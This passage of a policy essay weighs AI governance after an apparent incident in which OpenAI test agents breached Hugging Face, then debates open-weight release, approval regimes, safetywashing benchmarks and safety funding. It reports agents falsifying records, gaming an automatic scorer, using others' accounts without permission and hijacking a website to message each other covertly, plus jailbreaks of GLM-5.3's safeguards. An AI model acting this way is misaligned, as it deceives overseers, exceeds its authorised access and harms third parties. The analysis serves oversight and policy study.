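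Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule addresses slow responses better than poor judgment. On 27 June, staff understood what the agents were doing and still let the test run.

The two sides are more likely to disagree about how long to stop. Pausing one test causes little disruption, but OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered evidence that the models were aligned. Someone who blames the breach on weak barriers might restart once the barriers were fixed, while someone who blames the models' aims would first want to know whether those had changed.

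### Did OpenAI have to report it?

In August, a California official said that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold. Nobody was hurt, so the only trigger that could apply was the one for deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had gone through its conditions in July and found each of them uncertain. They wrote before anyone had published the evidence of falsified records, which changes part of the analysis:

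- **Deceptive techniques.** Arnold and Llerena did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They had.
- **Subverting the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and neither investigation found much sign that they were trying to fool people. A regulator could count the scorer as part of OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI could reply that it only measures performance.
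- **Outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.** ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking within set limits, not deception or an attack on another company, so this condition is probably met.
- **A materially higher risk of catastrophe.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was limited and mass harm still seemed remote. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" about models escaping human control, which makes the risk harder to dismiss.

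The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than when the official spoke, two weeks before the main reports came out, but it is still open to dispute. Illinois has a law with the same definition, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

European law has a different gap, because its duties apply only once a model is on the market. The main model in the attack never was, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The argument that the duties did not apply is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. The report in that title concerns a separate case from the spring, in which OpenAI agents took over a disused German website to pass messages to one another. The OECD's non-binding framework clearly covers the Hugging Face breach.

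A duty to report any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would have applied without anyone having to decide whether the agents were deceptive. It might also have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but if staff had investigated the internet access they noticed at the time, Hugging Face could have had six weeks' warning.

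In August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Fortune, 2026). People could support this requirement whether or not they think AI systems have goals.

### Changing the models or punishing the company

OpenAI will also change its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. On the non-agentic view, this is an ordinary fix, and removing impossible tasks from the tests might achieve much of the same effect.

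*Changed training* is less dependable on the agentic picture. If graders penalise only the cheating they detect, a model could learn to cheat in ways they miss, and these agents were already reasoning carefully about what the scorer would notice. A fall in visible cheating would then be weak evidence that the cheating had stopped. The new training is worth trying under both pictures, but only the non-agentic one gives OpenAI much reason to relax its other precautions if the cheating seems to stop.

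*Company liability* appeals most to people who see the breach as a management failure. The Alabama Attorney General's Office blames a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several other states were also looking into the incident. According to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026), Delaware served a subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

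Nguyen and colleagues fear that talk of rogue agents will weaken such cases. Whether it does depends on the legal rule. If a court asks whether OpenAI took reasonable care, the company could argue that nobody expected agents to organise an attack. The warnings in May, June and early July would undermine that defence, whatever the court thought about the agents' aims.

The law could also make the company pay for the damage no matter how careful it was, which is called strict liability. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants the law to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", a category that traditionally carries strict liability. Courts have long applied a similar rule to dangerous wild animals, so the owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the damage it does, even though the tiger has aims of its own.

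## Where do the two pictures call for opposite measures?

After the Hugging Face breach, people in both camps could want OpenAI to isolate its tests and watch its agents more closely. They would find it much harder to agree on whether to let everyone download a model that hacks that well. Open release helps defenders if AI is only a tool, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to have aims of its own.

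This is part of a larger choice between *nonproliferation* and *resilience*. Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or bans on publishing weights. Resilience means expecting many actors to obtain it anyway and trying to limit the harm they can do. A country can do some of both, but the strategies conflict when defenders need models that nonproliferation would keep from the public.

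### The case against nonproliferation

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if AI became superintelligent. Governments could then monitor the few actors who controlled it. They oppose nonproliferation because they expect it to fail and to do damage.

They start from the fact that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and even a very expensive training run is cheap for a state. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, have reached a similar conclusion about hacking and no longer believe that anyone can confine hacking abilities to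 well-meaning people.

People who expect superintelligence can answer that having the best model matters more than being able to build a good one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the team behind *AI 2027*, predicts that self-improving AI will eventually be able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. If AI made research ten times faster (an invented figure), a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of research at today's pace. Very few people could then have the most dangerous systems, even if knowledge of how to build AI were widespread. This answer does not require AI systems to have goals.

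Narayanan and Kapoor also expect enforcement to become harsher, because as training gets cheaper, inspectors have to watch more and smaller data centres, and criminals ignore licences. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military force, but the controls were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI. To keep dangerous abilities from the public, governments would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps where researchers may move.

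Advanced chips are closer to being a bottleneck than Kapoor and Narayanan allow, though this is becoming less true. People who hold the agentic view can still support restrictions even if they accept that enforcement will get harder. They think controls need to last only until researchers know how to keep powerful systems in check, and that model weights can't be recalled once published. The difficulty of enforcement is therefore a much stronger objection to permanent restrictions than to a delay of a few years. Anyone who wants a delay should still answer Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where the restrictions would stop.

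They also worry about concentration. If most hospitals and banks rely on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. A society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if a model's weights leaked.

The argument against having many developers is that each one is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer of very powerful AI independently has a 2% chance per year of losing control of a system. The chance of at least one loss is about 6% a year with three developers and about 45% with thirty. If one loss is enough to end human control, three developers are far safer than thirty. But if a loss harms only that developer's customers, and the developers have equal shares of the market, an average of 2% of customers suffer each year in either case,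 and having thirty developers makes it very unlikely that everyone suffers at once. So people who disagree about whether AI development should be concentrated in a few companies may be disagreeing about whether a single failure could end human control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, warns that one failure might be enough.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor think defences work best close to where the harm would occur. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and software makers can pay people to report flaws. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited from these programs because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

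People who expect a superintelligent adversary reply that it would look for the weakest barrier. An experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how this can happen even with current AI. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before the updates reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how the model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen a user's files when the user merely visited a web page. The remedy, shipping updates sooner, is itself a downstream defence. A superintelligent system might find gaps nobody had thought of, but no experiment on today's models can show how many there would be.

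### Open release

The table applies the dispute to three decisions that governments and companies have to make.

| Decision | If AI systems don't have goals | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a powerful model's weights | Defenders, researchers and small companies gain, but so do criminals | Nobody can correct or switch off the copies |
| Require approval before release | Useful products arrive later, though defenders get time to prepare | Officials can stop a dangerous model before it spreads, if tests reveal the danger |
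| Keep the most advanced work in a few hands | Power is concentrated, and one flaw affects everyone | There are fewer developers to monitor and fewer chances of losing control |

The importance of the first decision depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index of general ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

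The lag in hacking is longer. In October 2026 it was six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

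People who favour resilience conclude from these figures that keeping a model closed gives defenders months to prepare, and that they should use that time. AISI likewise describes the gap as preparation time. But six months is of little use to a hospital that updates its software once a year.

The figures are worse news for the agentic side. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will probably be available to everyone within a year, so it isn't enough for the leading companies to secure their weights. People who fear that ability would have to prevent anyone from training such a model, or persuade the developers of open models to hold back. An American ban on open release would remove Ergo but leave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model.

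Events since strong open models appeared are hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if someone had published the weights of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that April. GLM-5.3 had comparable hacking skills, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of new harm. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous. A rise in reported flaws can't settle whether he was right, because reports also increase when defenders find and fix more flaws. And hardly anyone expects GLM-5.3 to take over the world, so even a quiet year would be weak evidence about the risk from far more capable systems.

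Developers of open models have tried to make them safer, with limited success, using methods that weren't meant to change any goals the models might have. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related material from the model's training data, a measure that users can't simply switch off. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this reduced the model's success rate on an internal test of writing working attacks from 90.5% to 81.0%.

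People who don't believe AI systems have goals can also oppose open release. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk, and a terrorist could use AI to make one whether or not the AI has goals. Kapoor and Narayanan say their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Someone who thinks attackers gain more in biology and defenders gain more in computer security could reasonably want some models open and others closed.

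### Approval before release

Kapoor and Narayanan call approval an extraordinary measure. They use the term for interventions that restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. A licensing law passed by Congress would do the first two but not the third. They therefore think such a law would need a strong justification, though they accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders more time.

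Some offer encryption as a warning against requiring official approval for AI systems. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. If AI is a tool, requiring approval could easily repeat that mistake. The comparison is much weaker if AI systems have goals, because encryption software had no reason to mislead the officials examining it.

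That possibility also makes approval less reliable, because officials would have to rely mostly on tests. So they should also ask whether the developer could contain the model if it resisted.

A government's power to block a model also stops at its border. In June 2026 a US government directive made Anthropic disable two models for all customers worldwide, and the next morning Z.ai made its GLM-5.2 model available to subscribers, according to Nolan's *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. Z.ai published the model's weights soon afterwards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a broader pattern in which some American companies are slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese companies press ahead. Requiring approval in one country may still prevent the first release of a new ability, as long as that country's companies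 lead.

### A few developers or many

The main advantage of having only a few leading developers is that they are easier to monitor. METR could place six people inside Anthropic, but nobody has enough skilled evaluators to do the same at a hundred companies. Having few developers doesn't guarantee close monitoring, however. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover that its own agents were responsible.

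Concentration also has drawbacks under the agentic picture. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff have the deep access that some safety research requires. This restriction matters most if alignment is difficult and urgent. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger of concentration, because a company or government with sole control of a powerful, obedient system could use it against its rivals or its own citizens.

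Centralised safety measures may give AI systems more power. A company that doesn't trust its users might let the model decide which requests are safe and read users' search histories to judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this, and anyone who fears that models have their own aims has even more reason to object.

### Staged access and triggers

One way to reconcile the camps is to give defenders a model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and trusted partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Roughly five months passed before GLM-5.3 offered similar capabilities to everyone. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but it published the weights after only two weeks of testing, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

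Staged access is reversible as long as the model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can cancel an account. That makes it acceptable under both pictures, but somebody has to choose which defenders get access. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced tools shouldn't belong only to a few developers of closed models, and that smaller security teams and the makers of open-source software need them too. The Firefox experiment raises another problem. Each fix that a trusted partner publishes can also show attackers where the flaw was, so a head start is worth most when updates reach users quickly.

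The camps could also agree in advance on conditions that would change the policy. Moonshot already has a rule of this kind, which is that its open models should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. It says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But this limit rises whenever closed models improve, and the rule sets no final ceiling. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in hacking has broadly held while the ability of freely available models has risen. On three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro now does about as well as a closed model from June.

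Anyone who fears an AI takeover needs a fixed limit on publishing model weights. Developers could promise to stop publishing the weights of leading models once any model, open or closed, can copy itself to rented servers and keep running there without help. In return, governments could promise to drop an approval requirement if open models of a certain ability have circulated for two years without a rise in successful attacks on hospitals. Both sides could check whether either condition had been met.

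Open models lag behind closed ones, so an ability that appears in a closed model gives a few months' warning before an open one has it. That is too little time to write a law, so the rule would have to be in force before anyone met the condition. It would have to bind Moonshot and Z.ai as well as American companies.

### Can an irreversible step be cautious?

Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to pursue openness "cautiously" for now, along with more competition and a wider variety of regulators. They also advise policymakers to be better prepared to change course if AI develops differently than expected. A government can easily reverse most of these measures, for example by merging its regulators or no longer encouraging new competitors, but it can't take back a published model.

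A policy of openness can be reversed by stopping future releases, but no one can recall a model that has already been released. The advice is therefore coherent only if every model published before the change of course would be tolerable even if the agentic picture turns out to be right. The last of those models is the most worrying, since it will probably be the most capable. Experience with equally capable closed models provides some evidence about it, but people can keep improving an open model with further training and better tools, so it may end up able to do more than anyone saw in the tests.

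A government might also be able to limit the use of a model that has already been released. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would fill the memory of nearly 40 H100 chips, so most people would need a cloud company to run it, and a government could order cloud companies to refuse. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, needs only four or five such chips, which a small business could own. In August 2025, a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year or less. A government that changed course quickly could still keep the largest models off most servers, but a year later people might be able to run equally capable models at home.

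## Does the shared list hide a dispute about priorities?

Disagreement about the six shared measures is harder to see than the argument over open release, because people can support all six and still rank them differently. For example, two people who both want incident reporting and secure weights may disagree about which should get the next grant or the next good engineer.

Critics of the shared list can put the charge like this:

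1. Money, skilled staff and political attention are limited, so more for one measure usually means less for something else.
2. A measure that helps under both pictures need not be the best use of those resources under either. In the invented example of the funder, reporting helped in both cases and was the best choice in neither.
3. People who agree that a measure helps have not said how much of it they want, or what they would give up for it.
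4. So an agreed list settles no ranking, and anyone who presents it as a strategy has left out the hardest part.

People already argue about priorities between AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a "distraction argument" that worrying about unlikely catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI already harms. On the opposing side, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that other issues will stop mattering once everyone is extinct. Neither side claims that the other's work is useless. They disagree about which work should come first, so a list that includes both capability evaluations and audits for discrimination would not satisfy either side.

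### Suspicious convergence

Some people go further and say that their favourite measure comes first whichever picture is right. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about choosing between good causes, warned in 2016 against this kind of "surprising and suspicious convergence". In his example, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is the best way to improve that too.

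Oliver could be right, but he probably isn't. If the two standards were unrelated and there were 50 charities, the best charity by one standard would also be the best by the other only one time in 50. Most standards are somewhat related. Running and throwing are, for example, because fit people tend to be good at both. Even so, the fastest runner is seldom the best thrower, because top athletes train for one at the expense of the other, and there are so many good throwers that one of them will probably beat the runner.

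Lewis suspects that Oliver wanted to support the opera all along and found the second argument afterwards. One warning sign is when someone changes their mind about an important question but keeps all their old recommendations. Lewis adds that this doesn't refute Oliver, since a biased person can still be right.

A researcher who took up interpretability to look for concealed goals might become convinced that AI systems have no goals, and then conclude that interpretability is also the best protection against criminals and accidents. That conclusion deserves suspicion. Interpretability does help with debugging, but someone who started with criminals and looked for the best defence would probably have thought of screening orders for synthetic DNA, or of getting hospitals to update their software, long before studying a model's activations. A campaigner for open models deserves the same suspicion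 if he comes to fear an AI takeover and then concludes that open models are the best protection against that as well.

The joint statement by the two camps mostly escapes this objection. It says that certain policies are sensible in any future, not that they are the best in every future, and Lewis thinks weaker claims like this are much less surprising. What is best for one cause is often pretty good for another, and he sees this as a promising basis for cooperation. Suspicion is appropriate when the claim that a policy is useful under both pictures becomes the claim that it is the top priority under both. Organisations that depend on grants have a reason to make the stronger claim, because it lets them ask both camps for money.

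### Capability work with a safety label

A shared list can also mislead people about priorities if some of the work on it does little for safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, measured anything besides general ability.

They took the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score for each model:

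$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_k w_k z_{ik}$$

Here *z<sub>ik</sub>* is model *i*'s result on test *k*, adjusted so that every test has the same average and spread. A standard statistical method finds the weights *w<sub>k</sub>* that best separate the models. The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation in their results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed.

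| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | It doesn't fall back on stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
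| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three benchmarks tracked general ability more closely than the capability tests tracked one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem, so a company could do better on them by training a bigger model, then announce the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing* and describe three ways it happens. People assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work in whatever terms will win a grant.

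A property can matter even if it correlates highly with general ability. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions will harm fewer patients, and someone who sees AI as a tool can fairly call that safety. But companies already pay for general ability because their customers want it, so safety funders add little by paying for it too.

Those results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Later work suggests that single scores can mislead in other ways. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and judges which were unsafe. Scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge when the researchers weighted safe and unsafe records equally, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe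 ones. On the benchmark's official score, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models tested. Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a good score on one is weak evidence of safety in general.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a safety benchmark measures potential for harm rather than skill. By that standard, GPT-5 may be worse than GPT-2, which was far too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

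Safetywashing is a weak objection to capability evaluations, because they are supposed to measure ability and nobody should count a high score as an improvement in safety. It is a bigger worry for interpretability and alignment research. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research because it had no established benchmarks, but a tool that finds faults in a model also helps the developer sell a better product. Funders who want to pay only for the safety benefit would have to ask what the company would have done anyway.

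### How people divide the effort now

Researchers and funders rank the measures by choosing what to work on and fund, even if no statement ranks them. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 761 (35%) were mainly about interpretability, 21 about policy and governance, and only 11 about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. None of Silva's 19 categories was specifically for weight security, halting or incident reporting.

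Conference papers are a poor measure of the field. Companies and institutes publish many of their evaluations as reports, and most security work is engineering that nobody writes up for a conference. But the count suggests that academic researchers choose topics partly because they are easy to study. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automatic scores, while about 1% studied people.

The answer also depends on what counts as safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a much broader definition to review 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, such as wrong labels that make an image classifier less accurate. The least common of their eight types of risk was undesirable behaviour, which included theoretical work on superintelligent machines. Silva would have put many of the papers about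 noisy data under reliability rather than safety. Anyone who says that safety research neglects or favours one of the pictures should therefore say which papers they counted.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) give a more direct ranking in *Expert Survey*. They asked 53 specialists to rate technical research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant how far solving the area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability meant how much progress an extra $10 million could buy in two years. They multiplied the two averages to get each area's overall score.

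| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming and related behaviour | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Evaluations for hacking | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.1 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
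| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |

The experts rated hacking evaluations and weight security as equally important, but thought $10 million would buy much more progress on the evaluations. This illustrates the critics' second premise, since the next dollar can achieve much more on one measure than on another that is equally important. A funder with $500 million might reasonably put security first, because O'Brien and colleagues think it needs larger programmes lasting several years.

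The ranking is not very reliable, because only three to eight people rated each area in the table, and the survey encouraged them to rate the areas they knew best. If evaluators mostly rated evaluations, their enthusiasm may partly reflect the same bias as Oliver's. The survey also closed in March 2025 and left out policy, including export controls and reporting laws.

Money for AI safety is much less scarce than it was. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expected to pass $1 billion for the year. The 2026 estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) total about $1.85 billion across 13 funders, with some money counted twice because one funder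 passed it to another. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the total.

With that much money available, people who can spend it well may be harder to find than donors. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The essay is a job advertisement, so it may exaggerate the shortage, but the growth in grants makes the claim believable.

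The money may not last, either. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of grants to the stock market listings of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, reports that Anthropic has since gone public. Because many donors' fortunes depend on AI, Chen asks how much funding would survive if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. If funding fell, funders would have to make the choices that they can partly avoid now.

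None of these figures shows how much money goes to each of the six measures. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, for example, finds that 86% of the fund's grants went to AI, but does not identify the kind of AI work. Manifund does list individual donors' priorities. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, favours certifying data centres, speed limits on AI and off-switches. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI concentrates on biological and cyber defences, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. The shared list does not set priorities among the measures, and in practice a few donors are setting them.

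### Four replies to the charge

Some shared measures need so few resources that they hardly compete with other priorities. OpenAI could have kept a full inventory of its running models before July 2026 without taking anyone away from alignment research. This reply answers the first premise, but only for measures that need little of every relevant resource. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even the "easy" policies that both sides support to be very hard to achieve. They add that if people can't manage these, there is little hope for the more radical measures that some want. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years could answer that there isn't time to do the easy things first.

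*Diminishing returns* answer the second premise. Suppose that quadrupling the money for a measure only doubles the benefit, and that each camp thinks its own favourite is worth twice as much as the other camp's. If a share *x* of the budget goes to a camp's favourite and the rest to the other's, that camp values the result at

$$V(x) = 2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{1-x}$$

The camp's best choice by its own values is *x* = 0.8, worth about 2.24. Spending everything on its favourite measure is worth only 2. An even split is worth 2.12, about 95% of the best possible result, and the same holds for the other camp. Each camp loses little by compromising in such a case, and a measure that is nobody's first choice can still deserve some money.

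The two camps still disagree about how to divide the money. Each would give 20% to the other's favourite measure but wants the remaining 60% for its own. If the experts in the survey are right about weight security, a funder who spreads money thinly might spend too little on it to secure a data centre.

A coalition may also be able to pass a law that neither camp could pass alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict cap on training would be worth 10 to one camp but has a 5% chance of becoming law, while a reporting law would be worth 3 and has a 50% chance. On average, campaigning for the cap is worth 0.5 and campaigning for the reporting law is worth 1.5. This is another answer to the second premise, because the best use of political attention depends on the chance of success. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that presenting safety mainly as protection against extinction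 drives away researchers with other concerns and makes people who doubt the danger resist safety measures.

It is less clear whether such a coalition would hold together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found several research problems that safety and ethics researchers share. But Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations in their sample stayed within one of the two groups, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. Writing papers together is different from campaigning together, but connections that depend on so few papers could easily break. Passing a modest law can also make a stronger one less likely, if legislators decide that they have dealt with AI and move on.

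The last reply is that people can set priorities later, with better information, if the shared measures produce evidence about which picture is right. This reply accepts the first three premises but makes the conclusion less worrying. The people behind the joint statement are developing measurements that would help with this. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their ranking of AI agents into an early warning system, according to their guide in AI as Normal Technology.

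Those projects mostly measure how capable AI is and how fast it is changing the world. They could settle much of the dispute between these two groups and still leave people unsure whether AI systems have goals. Evidence about goals is more likely to come from propensity evaluations, interpretability and detailed incident reports. Securing a model's weights, however useful, reveals almost nothing about what goals the model has, if any. Anyone who relies on this reply should therefore still rank the list, putting the more informative measures first.

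### Three tests

None of these replies answers the third premise, because people who support a measure still have to say how much of it they want. Three tests can show how much a given agreement leaves out:

- **Would the measure's design change if people learned whether AI systems have goals?** If so, the two camps may agree on little more than a name.
- **Would each side rank it high by its own lights?** A measure can have everyone's support and be nobody's priority.
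- **What did people give up for it?** If nobody can say, either it was cheap or nobody compared it with anything else.

The entries below are judgments, and someone with different views about costs could change several of them.

| Measure | Would its design change? | Would each side rank it high? | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Somewhat: if models have goals, testers also need to check for deliberate failure | Yes, both | Scarce evaluators' time |
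| Interpretability | Yes: a search for hidden aims, or tools for debugging and explaining decisions | Many on the agentic side would; fewer on the other | Skilled researchers who could work on monitoring or evaluations |
| Compute governance | Yes: caps on all training, or controls on particular buyers | The agentic side would; the other mostly wouldn't, except for light reporting rules | Useful models, some privacy, and political attention |
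| Weight security | Somewhat: how far to restrict the company's own AI agents | Both, for models that should stay closed; they disagree about which those are | Years of engineering and easy access for outside researchers |
| Halting capability | Hardly for one system; a lot for a whole country | Both for one system; mainly the agentic side for a country | Little for one system; for a country, a great deal of freedom from government control |
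| Incident reporting | Slightly: how generously to protect companies that report | Probably in the middle for both | Some staff time, and some of the threat of lawsuits |

Capability evaluations come closest to passing all three tests. Incident reporting is cheap and would look much the same on either view, so the case for it doesn't depend on anyone making it their top priority. Compute governance does worst because the two camps would write different laws.

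The third test is the hardest to apply, because funders and governments publish the proposals they funded but rarely the ones they rejected. A foundation would show its priorities far more clearly by naming the best proposal it rejected in each round than by endorsing all six measures.
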